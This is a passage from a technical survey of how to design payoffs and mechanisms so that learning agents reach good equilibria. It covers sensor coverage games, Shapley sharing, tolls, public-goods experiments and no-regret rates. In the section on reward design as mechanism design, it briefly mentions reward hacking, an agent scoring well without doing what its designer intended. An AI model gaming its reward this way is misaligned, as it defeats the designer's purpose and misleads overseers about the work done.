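With equal sharing, an agent at B earns 4 and could earn 5 by joining the other agent at A. The only equilibrium therefore has both agents at A, and nobody monitors B. If each agent instead earns its marginal contribution, an agent sharing A earns nothing and moves to B, so the agents split up and welfare is 14.

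The drawback is that payments need not equal the total value the agents create. When both agents are at A, the site yields 10 and the agents receive nothing. This mismatch can persist in equilibrium. With a third agent, one equilibrium has two agents at A and one at B, which yields 14 and pays out 4. When agents help one another, payments can also exceed the value they create. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which three agents together produce 14 but their marginal contributions of 6, 6 and 3 total 15.

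A sharing rule is budget-balanced if the payments always add up to the value created. For machines under one owner, payoffs are only numbers in a program, so an imbalance does no harm. Budget balance matters if the agents are contractors who must be paid from the revenue.

Gopalakrishnan applies marginal contributions to a network of battery-powered sensors that choose their position, range and power. Suppose a sensor detects an event at some spot with probability 0.5. A second, identical sensor raises the probability of detection to 0.75, so its marginal contribution is a quarter of the value of detecting the event, minus a penalty for the power it uses. A sensor can compute this with information only from sensors whose areas overlap its own, and these are normally within radio range.

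### Payoffs from which an agent can learn

Giving every agent the whole of W as its payoff would also make welfare the potential. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who introduced marginal-contribution payoffs for learning agents in 1999 under the name "wonderful life utility", had two requirements for a good payoff: an action that raises the agent's payoff should also raise the system's welfare, and the payoff should respond mainly to the agent's own action rather than to everyone else's. Total welfare meets the first requirement but does badly on the second, which is the reason for the subtraction.

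Suppose 100 agents each choose between two private sites, one worth 10 and the other worth 4, and start by choosing at random. An agent's choice changes total welfare by 6, but the other 99 agents' choices make total welfare vary with a standard deviation of about 30. If the agent sees only total welfare, it needs about 200 trials of each action to estimate the difference with a standard error of 3. If it instead receives its marginal contribution, it gets exactly 10 or 4, so one trial of each action is enough.

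Parkes's "team" auction, in which every bidder earned roughly the winner's value, had the same defect. Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions does not remove all the noise, because an agent's payoff still changes when others join or leave a site it shares.

The designer also has some choice about what to subtract. Garrido-Merchán proves that replacing "doing nothing" with any fixed default action leaves the equilibria and the improving moves unchanged. The designer can therefore pick whichever default is easiest to compute or gives the least noisy payoffs.

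### How free is the designer?

If the payments must balance, the designer needs a rule for dividing each site's value among the agents there. Ideally, the rule guarantees a pure equilibrium regardless of which sites exist and which agents can reach them.

Equal sharing can fail this test when agents differ. Suppose a weak sensor produces 1 at a site, a strong one produces 5, and together they produce 6, so equal sharing gives each of them 3. The weak sensor does better sharing a site, since 3 is more than 1, while the strong one does better alone, since 5 is more than 3. With two identical sites, the strong sensor keeps moving away and the weak one keeps following, so no pure equilibrium exists.

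The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint gains, avoids this. It imagines that the agents at a site arrived one at a time in random order, and pays each agent the average of what it would have added on arrival. For a set S of agents at a site with welfare function W, agent i receives

Σ [ |T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|! ] × [ W(T ∪ {i}) − W(T) ],

where the sum runs over all sets T of other agents at the site. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in T arrive before i. The weak sensor always adds 1 and the strong one always adds 5, so neither has any reason to move. In the two-site example, the first arrival at A adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 5, as with equal sharing.

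The designer can vary this rule by making some arrival orders more likely than others, or by fixing that certain agents always count as arriving before others. The resulting rules are called the generalized weighted Shapley values. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that every budget-balanced rule that guarantees a pure equilibrium in all games with the given welfare functions belongs to this family. Earlier work had shown this only by constructing one especially difficult welfare function, which left open whether other rules could guarantee an equilibrium for less difficult ones.

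Without budget balance, the rule must still be a generalized weighted Shapley value, but the designer can choose a welfare function other than W for it. Marginal contributions are one example. The restriction remains because W affects the agents' behaviour only through their payments, and any rule is budget-balanced with respect to the total it pays out. The theorem for budget-balanced rules therefore applies with that total in place of W. The rest of the proof uses counterexamples. For each way a rule can fall outside the family, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues construct a game without a pure equilibrium, like the two-sensor game for equal sharing.

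All rules in the family produce potential games or a slight generalization of them. In this setting, a designer who insists on a pure equilibrium in every game therefore ends up with these games, even without restricting the design to make learning easier.

The theorem applies only when a rule must work in every game. A designer who knows more about the agents' options may be able to use rules outside the family. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues mention one that works in covering games where each agent can choose only one site. Computation can also narrow the choice. For 30 agents at one site, the Shapley formula has 2²⁹ terms per agent, about 537 million, although it simplifies greatly when only the number of agents matters. A marginal contribution takes two evaluations of W.

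### Protecting the worst equilibrium harms the best

An equilibrium that is guaranteed to exist may still have low welfare. Most of the known results on welfare concern problems with diminishing returns (submodular problems), where an extra agent at a site adds no more than the previous one did. In these problems, if each agent's payoff is its marginal contribution to welfare, the best equilibrium is optimal and the worst has at least 50% of the maximum welfare. With Shapley payoffs, the guarantee is 50% for both the best and the worst equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan reports that no budget-balanced rule that divides each site's value separately and always has an equilibrium can guarantee more than 50%, even for the best equilibrium.

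Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions can leave them in a poor arrangement. Suppose one agent can cover site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 9, and a second agent can cover A or site C, worth 1. The best arrangement puts the first agent at B and the second at A, for a total of 19. But if the first agent is at A and the second at C, neither gains by moving. The first agent's reward would drop from 10 to 9, and the second's would drop from 1 to 0 because A is already covered. Welfare therefore stays at 11. If A and B were worth almost the same and C almost nothing, it would stay near 50% of the optimum.

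A designer can break this deadlock by rewarding agents for joining an occupied site. If the second agent receives enough at A, it moves there, and the first agent then prefers B. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study how large this reward should be. The designer must choose the numbers f(1), f(2), f(3), ... before knowing the sites or the agents. When j agents are at a site, each receives a fraction f(j) of the site's value.

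Martin Gairing found the list that gives the highest guarantee for the worst equilibrium. When up to ten agents can use a site, it begins 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180. For large numbers of agents, it guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the optimum. Unless P = NP, no centralized algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee more, so by this measure decentralization loses nothing once the agents have reached an equilibrium. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) gives exact guarantees for a wider range of problems, and these often match or improve on those of the best approximation algorithms.

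But payments large enough to move agents out of one bad arrangement can also keep them in another, as the same payments do in the original two-site example. Two agents at A now earn 4.18 each, more than the 4 available at B, so both stay and welfare is 10 instead of 14.

Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that no list f escapes this conflict, provided its numbers never increase. If the best equilibrium is always optimal, the guarantee for the worst cannot exceed 50%. If the worst has the full 63%, the guarantee for the best is also only 63%. Their formulas give the intermediate cases, one of which appears in the second row:

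| Fraction paid to each of 2 agents, and of 3 | Guarantee for the worst equilibrium | Guarantee for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (marginal contributions) | 50% | 100% |
| 1/3 and 0 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.418 and 0.254 (Gairing) | 63% | 63% |

The middle rule gives the best outcome in both examples. Each agent at a shared site A receives 3.33, which is enough to draw the second agent away from C but not enough to keep both agents at A when one could move to a site worth 4. The rule fails if site B is worth 3.3, because both agents then stay at A and produce 10 out of a possible 13.3.

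The guarantee that matters depends on the learning rule. Joint strategy fictitious play may stop at any pure equilibrium, so the designer needs a guarantee for the worst one. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time picks an action with probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is the payoff from that action and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. In a potential game, the long-run probability of each joint action is then proportional to e^(Φ/T), where Φ is its potential, so log-linear learning favors joint actions with higher potential.

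When each agent's payoff is its marginal contribution, the potential Φ equals welfare, so in the two-site example the agents are split between A and B about 82% of the time at T = 4 and 99% of the time at T = 1. With equal sharing, the potential is highest when both agents are at A, and the same learning rule leads them there as T falls. The two design steps are therefore less separate than the comparison with the Internet Protocol suggests. Any suitable rule will reach an equilibrium, but the designer has to consider the payoffs and the rule together to know which one. Low temperatures can also make learning very slow.

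### Adding a state

Marden and Wierman proposed getting around some of these limits by letting payoffs depend on a state as well as on the current actions. A state is a variable that the system carries from one round to the next or computes from the agents' situation. The designer can use it to base payoffs on information that a fixed sharing rule must leave out.

Ramaswamy and colleagues use this idea to avoid the conflict in covering games. Their rule gives each agent either its marginal contribution or Gairing's reward. The agent first finds the most valuable site it could cover that no other agent covers. It then finds the most valuable uncovered site within reach of a wider group, which includes the agent itself, the agents whose sites it could take, the agents whose sites those agents could take, and so on. If the first site is at least as valuable as the second, the agent receives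 its marginal contribution. Otherwise, it receives Gairing's reward.

In the three-site example, the second agent is at C and has no better move of its own. But it could take A from the first agent, which could then cover B, worth 9. Gairing's payment therefore applies, and the second agent moves to A, displacing the first. In the two-site example, each agent can reach B directly, so marginal contributions apply and the agents split up. The best equilibrium is now always optimal, and the worst still has the 63% guarantee. The drawback is that information about uncovered sites has to travel along chains of agents. If every agent's payoff were the total welfare instead, the worst-case guarantee would still be only 50%.

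Li and Marden use a state for a different purpose, to let agents optimize a shared cost when each can communicate only with its neighbours. Suppose three agents stand in a line and the cost depends on all three decisions. Agent 1 cannot see agent 3's decision, so it cannot compute its own effect on the total cost. In Li and Marden's design, each agent keeps an estimate of everyone's decision and exchanges parts of these estimates with its neighbours. The exchanges keep the average of all the estimates of a decision equal to the decision itself.

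Each agent then minimizes the sum of the system's cost, calculated from its own and its neighbours' estimates, and a penalty for disagreement between its estimates and theirs. The result is a state-based version of a potential game. In the conference version of the article, Li and Marden prove that play is at an equilibrium only if all the estimates are correct and the decisions minimize the true cost. Their proof requires the communication network to be connected and to meet a mild further condition, such as having an odd number of agents.

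This eliminates the gap between the best and worst equilibria, but only for smooth, convex cost functions, which have no inferior local minimum where the agents could get stuck. The problem of choosing which site to cover does not have a cost function of this kind.

### Payoffs for agents that may stop early

All these guarantees apply at equilibrium, which agents in a potential game can take exponentially long to reach. In *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games*, Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for payoffs that give good results after a single round. Each agent starts with nothing selected, and the agents take turns choosing their best reply, once each.

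Payoffs designed to make the worst equilibrium as good as possible can do very badly here. Suppose ten agents can all cover a site A, worth 100. The first has no other option, and the other nine also have private sites worth 41, 25, 17, 13, 11, 9, 8, 7 and 6. Under Gairing's rule, the second agent can earn 41.8 at A, more than the 41 at its own site, so it joins the first. The third can earn 25.4 at A, so it joins too, as do all the rest. After one round, welfare is 100 out of a possible 237. In the second round, four agents leave for their own sites, and play reaches an equilibrium with welfare of 196. With marginal contributions, the other nine agents would have gone straight to their own sites, and welfare would have been the full 237.

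The loss grows slowly with the number of agents. With 1,000 agents in a similar arrangement, the first round would still produce about 20% of the optimum. But with enough agents the share can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and Konda and colleagues prove that payoffs chosen to make the worst equilibrium as good as possible guarantee no positive fraction of the optimum after one round.

The best guarantee for one round depends on how quickly returns diminish. Konda and colleagues measure this by the curvature C, which is 0 if every extra agent adds as much as the first and 1 if extra agents eventually add nothing. The table compares three guarantees:

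| | Formula | C = 0.5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare as every agent's payoff, one round | 1/(1 + C) | 67% | 50% |
| Payoffs tuned for one round | 1 − C/2 | 75% | 50% |
| Payoffs tuned for the worst equilibrium, at equilibrium | 1 − C/e | 82% | 63% |

A single round therefore provides most of the guarantee at equilibrium. Konda and colleagues also show that adding any fixed number of rounds does not raise the one-round guarantee.

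These are worst cases, and typical cases differ much less. In 100 random problems with 20 sensors and 30 locations, Konda and colleagues found only small average differences between the three kinds of payoff, and almost no improvement after two rounds. The payoffs tuned for one round still had the best worst case after that round. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) extends the analysis to payoffs tuned for any finite number of rounds, and confirms that tuning for equilibrium can make early play arbitrarily bad. A designer who expects conditions to change often should therefore choose the payoffs that work best in the time the agents will have.

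### Reward design as mechanism design

Programmers do something similar when they write reward functions for learning agents, though they usually don't think of it as setting a game. Garrido-Merchán argues that reward design and mechanism design are the same activity. The reward function corresponds to the mechanism's payment rule, and the agents' learned behavior corresponds to its equilibrium. Reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer intended, corresponds to a mechanism in which participants gain by misreporting.

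Garrido-Merchán equates marginal-contribution rewards with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the harm its presence does to the others. The comparison is useful, but the two make different assumptions about what would happen without the agent. A marginal contribution holds the others' actions fixed, while VCG allows those actions to change.

In the two-site example, the agent at A has a marginal contribution of 10. Under VCG, if each site's value belongs to the agent that covers it, this agent pays 6, because without it the other agent would earn 10 at A instead of 4 at B. It keeps 4, and so does the agent at B, which pays nothing. Both schemes align the agent's interest with total welfare, because the agent cannot affect the amount subtracted in either one. But VCG requires working out the best arrangement without each agent in turn, which is much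 harder in a large system than removing one agent from the current arrangement.

VCG payments also induce participants to reveal what they privately value. The owner of a sensor network does not need this, because the engineer who wrote the sensors' payoffs already knows them. But when the machines belong to different owners, each owner can program its machine to pursue its own interests, so the designer no longer knows the payoffs.

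## Mechanisms for people whose preferences cannot be chosen

A town that wants to build a park can set taxes and ask residents what the park is worth to them, but it can't choose their preferences or check their answers. If it relies on voluntary contributions, residents tend to wait for others to pay. Starting with Theodore Groves and John Ledyard in 1977, economists found tax schemes that lead to the efficient amount of the public good in equilibrium, when each resident's answer is a best reply to the others' answers.

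When experimenters tried such schemes, people often failed to reach the equilibrium. *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision* concluded that good incentives and a balanced budget do not guarantee good results when people have to learn. Some economists therefore also required that the mechanism give people a game they can learn to play, whatever their preferences.

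### Bounding play from above and below

Supermodular games, in which agents want to raise their actions when others do, were an early candidate. When payoffs are smooth and each action is a single number, the exact condition is that ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of agents. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that if actions have upper and lower limits, such a game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and that under a wide range of learning rules, play ends up between them.

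Their condition on learning is weak. Players must "eventually abandon strategies that perform consistently badly", as quoted in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (Chen and Gazzale, 2004). A strategy performs badly in this sense if some other strategy would have done better against everything the others have played recently. Replying to the last round or to the average of past play meets the condition.

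The joint-project game shows how the proof works. If the others all choose the maximum effort of 19, the best reply is 10. Any effort above 10 earns less than 10 even then, and the gap widens when the others work less, so adaptive players eventually stop choosing efforts above 10. Repeating the argument from 10 lowers the ceiling to 9 and finally to 8, the higher equilibrium. The floor stays at 0, the lower equilibrium. The theorem therefore guarantees only that efforts end up between 0 and 8.

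Now suppose the designer requires an effort of at least 5. The best reply to 5 is 8, so the lower bound on effort rises to 8, which is also the upper bound, and every adaptive rule leads to 8.

| Step | Ceiling | Floor without a minimum | Floor with a minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The theorem sets no time limit, since players may take many rounds to abandon a bad action. But it allows players to use different rules, and in related results they need very little information. A rule by Mathieu Faure and co-authors, in which players look only at how their own payoff changed after their last move, converges to a stable equilibrium in all games of this kind with continuous actions.

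Play can still settle outside the bounds when players learn from payoffs at very different speeds. The small game in which Greenwald's slow player learned to lead is supermodular and has a single equilibrium, but play settled on a different outcome. The slow player judged each action by what it earned after the fast player had adjusted, while Milgrom and Roberts compare actions with the other players' actions held fixed.

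### Using taxes to make a game supermodular

*Supermodular mechanism design* (Mathevet, 2010) showed that designers can often add the missing property through payments. In its main example, two agents have private types θ₁ and θ₂, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Providing x units of a public good is worth θ₁x − x² to agent 1 and θ₂x + x²/2 to agent 2. Their combined value is highest at x = θ₁ + θ₂, so the designer asks the agents for their types.

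A standard scheme pays each agent the expected effect of its report on the other, assuming the other is truthful. This makes truth-telling an unstable equilibrium. Suppose both agents overstate their types by 0.1. Agent 1, who dislikes large amounts of the good, wants to compensate by understating by about 0.2, while agent 2 wants to keep overstating by about 0.1. In general, agent 1 wants a bias of about −2 times agent 2's, and agent 2 wants to match agent 1's. If both play best replies, small biases roughly quadruple every four rounds until reports hit their limits, after which play cycles.

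Mathevet's remedy adds the following term to agent i's payment, where hats mark reports:

ρᵢ θ̂ᵢ (θ̂ⱼ − 1/2).

A high report now earns more when the other agent's report is above average and less when it is below. If the other agent is truthful, its report averages 1/2, so the extra term averages zero and truth-telling remains an equilibrium. Agent 1 now prefers a bias about (ρ₁ − 2) times agent 2's bias, and agent 2 prefers one about (ρ₂ + 1) times agent 1's. The game is supermodular if neither multiplier is negative.

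| ρ₁ and ρ₂ | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −2 and 1 | Best replies cycle |
| 2.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Truth-telling is the only equilibrium, and learning leads to it |
| 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | Truth-telling is unstable, and other equilibria exist |

If a mechanism makes truth-telling an equilibrium for a given outcome rule, a supermodular mechanism usually can too. The main condition is a limit on how much one agent's higher report can reduce another's gain from reporting higher. The condition holds when there are finitely many types, or when values and outcomes vary smoothly. It fails in a standard auction with continuous types, where a tiny change in a report can move the whole item from one bidder to another. In that case the designer can only approximate the auction, for example by giving the item to the highest bidder with high probability.

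The last row of the table shows the danger of adding too much complementarity. The extra equilibria include one where both agents always report 0 and another where both always report 1. The bounds on learning then cover every possible report, and even a small initial bias leads the agents away from the truth. Mathevet proves that weaker complementarities bring the lowest and highest equilibria closer together, so the designer should add only as much as supermodularity requires. He also gives a condition under which truth-telling is the only equilibrium, which is roughly that agents' own types must influence their reports more than the other agents' reports do.

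The extra payments expose agents to risk. With ρ₁ = 2.5, if agent 1 reports 0.8, it gains 0.8 when agent 2 reports 0.9 and loses 0.8 when agent 2 reports 0.1. The extra payments can also unbalance the budget. In the two-agent example, ρ₁ must be at least 2 and ρ₂ at least −1, so their sum is at least 1, but the payments can cancel only if the sum is 0. With three or more agents, the designer can balance the budget for any efficient outcome rule that meets the main condition, but doing so sometimes makes the result of learning less predictable. In one of Mathevet's three-agent examples, learning can end at any reports under the balanced payments, while unbalanced payments keep the equilibria within a narrow range just below the truthful reports.

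### Best replies that shrink distances

Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, argue that the size of people's reactions matters more than their direction. They call a mechanism contractive if, for all the preferences it allows, best replies bring any two situations closer together:

d(β(m), β(m′)) ≤ ξ d(m, m′), with ξ < 1.

Here m and m′ are two lists of everyone's messages, β gives the best replies to them, and d measures distance. In Mathevet's example, the multipliers of 0.5 meet this condition, but the multipliers of 2 do not.

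A contractive game has exactly one equilibrium, and each round of best replies multiplies the distance to it by at most ξ. If ξ is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of that distance. If ξ is 0.99, the same reduction can take nearly 700 rounds. Healy and Mathevet prove that play also converges if people reply to a mixture of recent rounds, such as the average of the last five.

Healy and Mathevet apply this to Lindahl allocations, in which each person pays a personal price per unit of a public good. At these prices everyone wants the same amount, and the prices together cover its cost. They prove that if preferences vary enough and each message always affects the amount provided, no smooth mechanism in which each person sends a single number can both implement these allocations and be contractive.

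The proof relies on such a mechanism having to treat people as price takers, so each person's price depends only on the others' messages. Suppose the amount provided is the sum of n requests, and everyone's willingness to pay falls at the same rate as the amount grows. If one person requests an extra unit, each of the others wants to cut a unit, adjusted for any change in their own price. These price changes cancel out because the prices must always add up to the cost, so the other n − 1 people cut their requests by n − 1 units in total. With four people, an error of one unit leads to an error of three units in the opposite direction, and then to an error of nine units.

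Healy and Mathevet's mechanism avoids this with only two numbers per person, a request and a guess. People form an imaginary circle, and each requests an amount of the good and guesses the next person's request, scaled by a factor γ just below 1. The designer provides the average request. People pay one penalty for a wrong guess and another, weighted by a number δ, when the previous person guesses wrong about them. A person's price falls when others request more, which discourages that person from cutting their own request too far. In equilibrium all guesses are correct and nobody pays a penalty. With at least five people, additional terms balance the budget even while people are still learning.

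*A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) automates part of this work. Agents request amounts of several scarce resources and propose a price for each. The payments are quadratic functions of these messages, and the designer finds the coefficients by solving a system of matrix inequalities, a standard kind of optimization problem. With these coefficients, the game has a single equilibrium, which maximizes welfare. At that equilibrium, payments add up to zero and no agent does worse than it would by staying out.

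The agents in this mechanism know their own satisfaction only from random samples and see only totals for the other agents. Garjani and colleagues prove that the agents' average squared distance from equilibrium still falls to zero. They apply the mechanism to electric-car drivers choosing destinations and routes in the Sioux Falls road network. Their proof covers one learning algorithm, which the manager supplies, while Healy and Mathevet's covers a broad class of learning rules.

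### Congestion tolls without reports

A designer can sometimes avoid asking people anything. In work published from 2002 onwards, William Sandholm proposed charging each driver a toll equal to the delay the driver causes others. The toll produces a potential game for the same reason that marginal-contribution payoffs do, but it does not change drivers' preferences.

The two-link game can represent ten drivers choosing between two roads, with delays measured in minutes. In the version where link 2 always has a delay of 10, all ten drivers can end up on road 1 if there is no toll. Their total delay is then 100 minutes, compared with the best possible total of 75.

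A driver who joins k others on road 1 delays each of them by one minute, so the toll is the money value of k minutes. The driver's own trip takes k + 1 minutes, so trip and toll together are equivalent to 2k + 1 minutes. The driver adds the same amount to everyone's total travel time on road 1, which rises from k² to (k + 1)². For a fifth driver, trip and toll come to 9 minutes, less than the 10 on road 2, but for a sixth they would come to 11, so the drivers settle at five on each road.

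Now suppose some drivers dislike road 2 and would spend three extra minutes to avoid it. Each of them who takes road 2 adds three minutes of dislike to their own cost and to the total cost. The game is still a potential game, and the toll formula stays the same. The road authority needs to know the number of drivers, how delay depends on that number, and what a minute is worth to the delayed drivers, but not who dislikes which road. If the value of a minute is also private and varies between drivers, the authority can no longer use a traffic count to calculate the harm.

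Even with the toll, drivers who all reconsider at once can switch back and forth forever. Sandholm's results concern gradual processes, in which only a small share of a large population reconsiders at any moment. Healy and Mathevet add that payments usually cannot create a potential game in more general settings, where public and private goods come in continuous amounts and preferences vary widely.

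### Just short of supermodular

Chen and Gazzale tested whether people learn better in supermodular games. They used a mechanism that Hal Varian devised for a producer who harms a neighbour. The producer names the compensation per unit the neighbour will receive, and the neighbour names the tax per unit the producer will pay. The producer then decides how much to produce. Both pay a penalty if the two prices differ, and the neighbour's penalty is β times the squared difference. In equilibrium both name a price of 16, whatever β is, but the game is supermodular only if β is at least 20.

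The experiment involved 324 students in 27 sessions. They knew both payoff functions, chose prices from 0 to 40, and played 60 rounds with changing partners. In the 18 sessions summarized below, only β varied. The second column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how much the neighbour's best price changes when the producer's price rises by 1. The remaining columns describe play in the last 20 rounds.

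| β | Slope of neighbour's best reply | Neighbours naming 16 | Neighbours naming 15 to 17 | Producers naming 16 | Producers naming 15 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 6% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 20% | 61% | 13% | 46% |
| 20 | 0 | 28% | 58% | 25% | 48% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 32% | 65% | 22% | 44% |

Raising β from 0 to 18 greatly improved learning, although the game was still not supermodular. Raising it from 18 to 20 made no significant difference at the 5% level, though the increase in producers naming exactly 16 came close (p = 0.064). Raising it further to 40 made no significant difference either. In Chen and Gazzale's simulations, most of these patterns persisted in the long run.

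The slopes suggest that the threshold matters so little because, at β = 18, the neighbour's best price hardly depends on what the producer does. The game is then almost as easy as one in which the neighbour has a dominant strategy. But a higher β also makes mistakes more expensive. A price one unit from the best reply costs the neighbour 40 points (about 0.9 cents) at β = 0 and 60 points (about 1.4 cents) at β = 20, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of weaker dependence on the producer from the effect of more expensive mistakes.

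The poor results at β = 0 also show that theoretical stability can be too weak a test. If both players replied only to the last round, errors would halve every two rounds even at β = 0. People learned much less reliably, and even in the best treatment fewer than a third of prices were exactly right.

Experiments with Groves and Ledyard's scheme give stronger evidence that designers don't need supermodularity. With five people and the preferences used in those experiments, the game is contractive once a penalty parameter reaches 30, but supermodular only when it reaches 80. Healy and Mathevet report that people did not converge when the parameter was 1, converged very slowly at 10, and rapidly at 30 and above. Between 30 and 80, people still react in the opposite direction to the others, but too weakly to cause instability.

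Healy (2006), in *Learning dynamics for mechanism design*, compared five ways of funding a public good in the same laboratory environment, with preferences kept private. The participants' choices fit a simple model in which people respond to the average of the others' choices over the last few rounds, and a five-round average fit best. Healy proves that this kind of learning also leads to play between the lowest and highest equilibria of a supermodular game.

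| Mechanism | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | Came close to equilibrium |
| Groves–Ledyard | Came close to equilibrium |
| Proportional tax | Did not systematically converge |
| Walker | Did not systematically converge, and often ended up with less than they started with |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Reported truthfully in half of all decisions |

VCG was the most efficient of the five mechanisms. Most of the untruthful reports under it were close to the truth and earned the participant just as much. Mark Walker's mechanism has an efficient equilibrium from which everyone benefits, but it did badly because its best-reply dynamics are unstable. Under voluntary contributions, people learned an equilibrium that provides too little of the good.

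Payoffs during learning also matter. *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2011) compared Walker's mechanism with Taesung Kim's and with Yan Chen's, which can be supermodular. According to Healy and Mathevet, Kim's mechanism outperformed Chen's because it had smaller penalties and budget imbalances while people were away from equilibrium.

### How wide a range of preferences?

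These mechanisms all rely on some knowledge of what people might want. Mathevet's payments and Healy and Mathevet's stability results assume that money simply adds to a person's payoff, so having more of it does not change their taste for the public good. No design can remove every such restriction. In 1986, James Jordan proved that any well-behaved mechanism that implements competitive market allocations is unstable for some preferences under a wide class of learning rules. Kim extended the result to public goods a year later.

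Even with that assumption, preferences can be too flat, meaning that a person's willingness to pay for another unit hardly falls as the amount grows. A small change in price then makes them want a very different amount. Healy and Mathevet prove that no mechanism for Lindahl or market allocations can be contractive if preferences may be arbitrarily flat.

One reply is that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The experiments suggest that a designer loses little by slightly misjudging preferences and so choosing a game that is not quite supermodular. Researchers have also extended the methods to more kinds of preferences. For example, Taneva and Mathevet's *Finite Supermodular Design with Interdependent Valuations* covers cases where what one person knows affects what an outcome is worth to another, as when bidders have different information about an oil field.

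But Mathevet's method also requires the designer to know how types are distributed. The 1/2 in his two-agent example is the average type. If agent 2's type actually averages 0.6, agent 1 has the same incentive to misreport as if agent 2 were overstating by 0.1.

A cautious designer could instead allow for a very wide range of preferences, but this can make learning extremely slow. Suppose five people use Healy and Mathevet's two-number mechanism with γ = 0.8. The table below uses approximately the smallest δ that their theorem allows for each range of preferences. The last column shows how many rounds of simultaneous best replies remove 99.9% of an error shared by all five requests, if everyone has the flattest preferences in the range.

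| Fall in willingness to pay per extra unit | Smallest δ | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 to 10 | 2.5 | 550 |
| 0.01 to 100 | 25 | 55,000 |

The wider range requires stronger penalties to restrain people whose willingness to pay falls steeply. If everyone turns out to have flat preferences, these penalties make them mostly copy one another's requests and move very slowly towards the amount they want.

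## Leaving the game alone: settling for weaker equilibria, or steering the learners

A designer who knows little about what the agents want may face a choice between a game that suits too few of them and one they learn very slowly. Some theorists avoid this choice by leaving the game as it is. They either accept a weaker equilibrium, as long as welfare stays high, or influence the agents during learning through payments, play or expectations.

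### How fast regret falls

No-regret learners approach coarse correlated equilibrium in every finite game. For the exponential-weights rule, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge, a short calculation gives the rate. Tardos's *Networks Games 2* gives a version for costs. An agent has d actions, each of which costs between 0 and 1 in any round. It starts with a weight of 1 on every action and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by (1 − η)^c, where c is what the action cost or would have cost in that round, and η is a small learning rate.

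Let L be the agent's total expected cost over T rounds, and L\* the total cost of the best single action.

1. Since (1 − η)^c is at most 1 − ηc, a round in which the agent expects to pay ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most 1 − ηℓ, which is at most e^(−ηℓ). The total starts at d, so it ends no higher than d·e^(−ηL).
2. The best action alone ends with a weight of (1 − η)^(L\*), so the total ends no lower than that.
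3. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives L − L\* ≤ (ln d)/η + ηT, as long as η is at most 1/2.

With η = √(ln d / T), the average regret is at most 2√(ln d / T). An agent therefore needs 4 ln d/δ² rounds to bring its average regret down to δ. For δ = 0.1, that is about 277 rounds with two actions and 2,760 with a thousand. If every agent does this, the record of their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within δ.

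This bound does not depend on the number of agents, so the rule meets Kash and colleagues' standard of speed in every game, though only for a weaker equilibrium. The agents also need more information than stage learners, because they must learn what their unused actions would have cost. δ is a fraction of the largest possible cost, so if delays grow with the number of agents, reducing the error to a fixed number of seconds takes longer as agents are added.

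When an adversary picks the costs, no rule can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than √T. But agents who all learn gradually also change one another's costs gradually, so each can use the last round to predict the next. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) proved that a rule that predicts this way keeps total regret below a power of log T. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) reduced the bound to log T by slowing down any agent that is doing much better than its best fixed action.

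In August 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) removed the growth, so total regret stays below a constant however long play lasts. That constant rises with the 21st power of the number of agents. A month later, *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) reduced this to the cube, and *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) reduced it to the square root, with a bound of 96√n(2 + ln d) for n agents.

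For ten agents with two actions each, this bound guarantees an error of 0.001 after about 820,000 rounds, compared with 2.8 million for multiplicative weights. But for an error of 0.1 it requires about 8,200 rounds, while multiplicative weights requires 277. Going by these guarantees, a designer who accepts rough equilibria gains nothing from the newer rules. The guarantees for the newer rules also assume that each agent sees the exact expected payoff of every action it could have taken.

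### From low regret to good welfare

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor outcome, so the designer needs a separate welfare guarantee. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) showed that many proofs that bound welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium give the same bound for every coarse correlated equilibrium.

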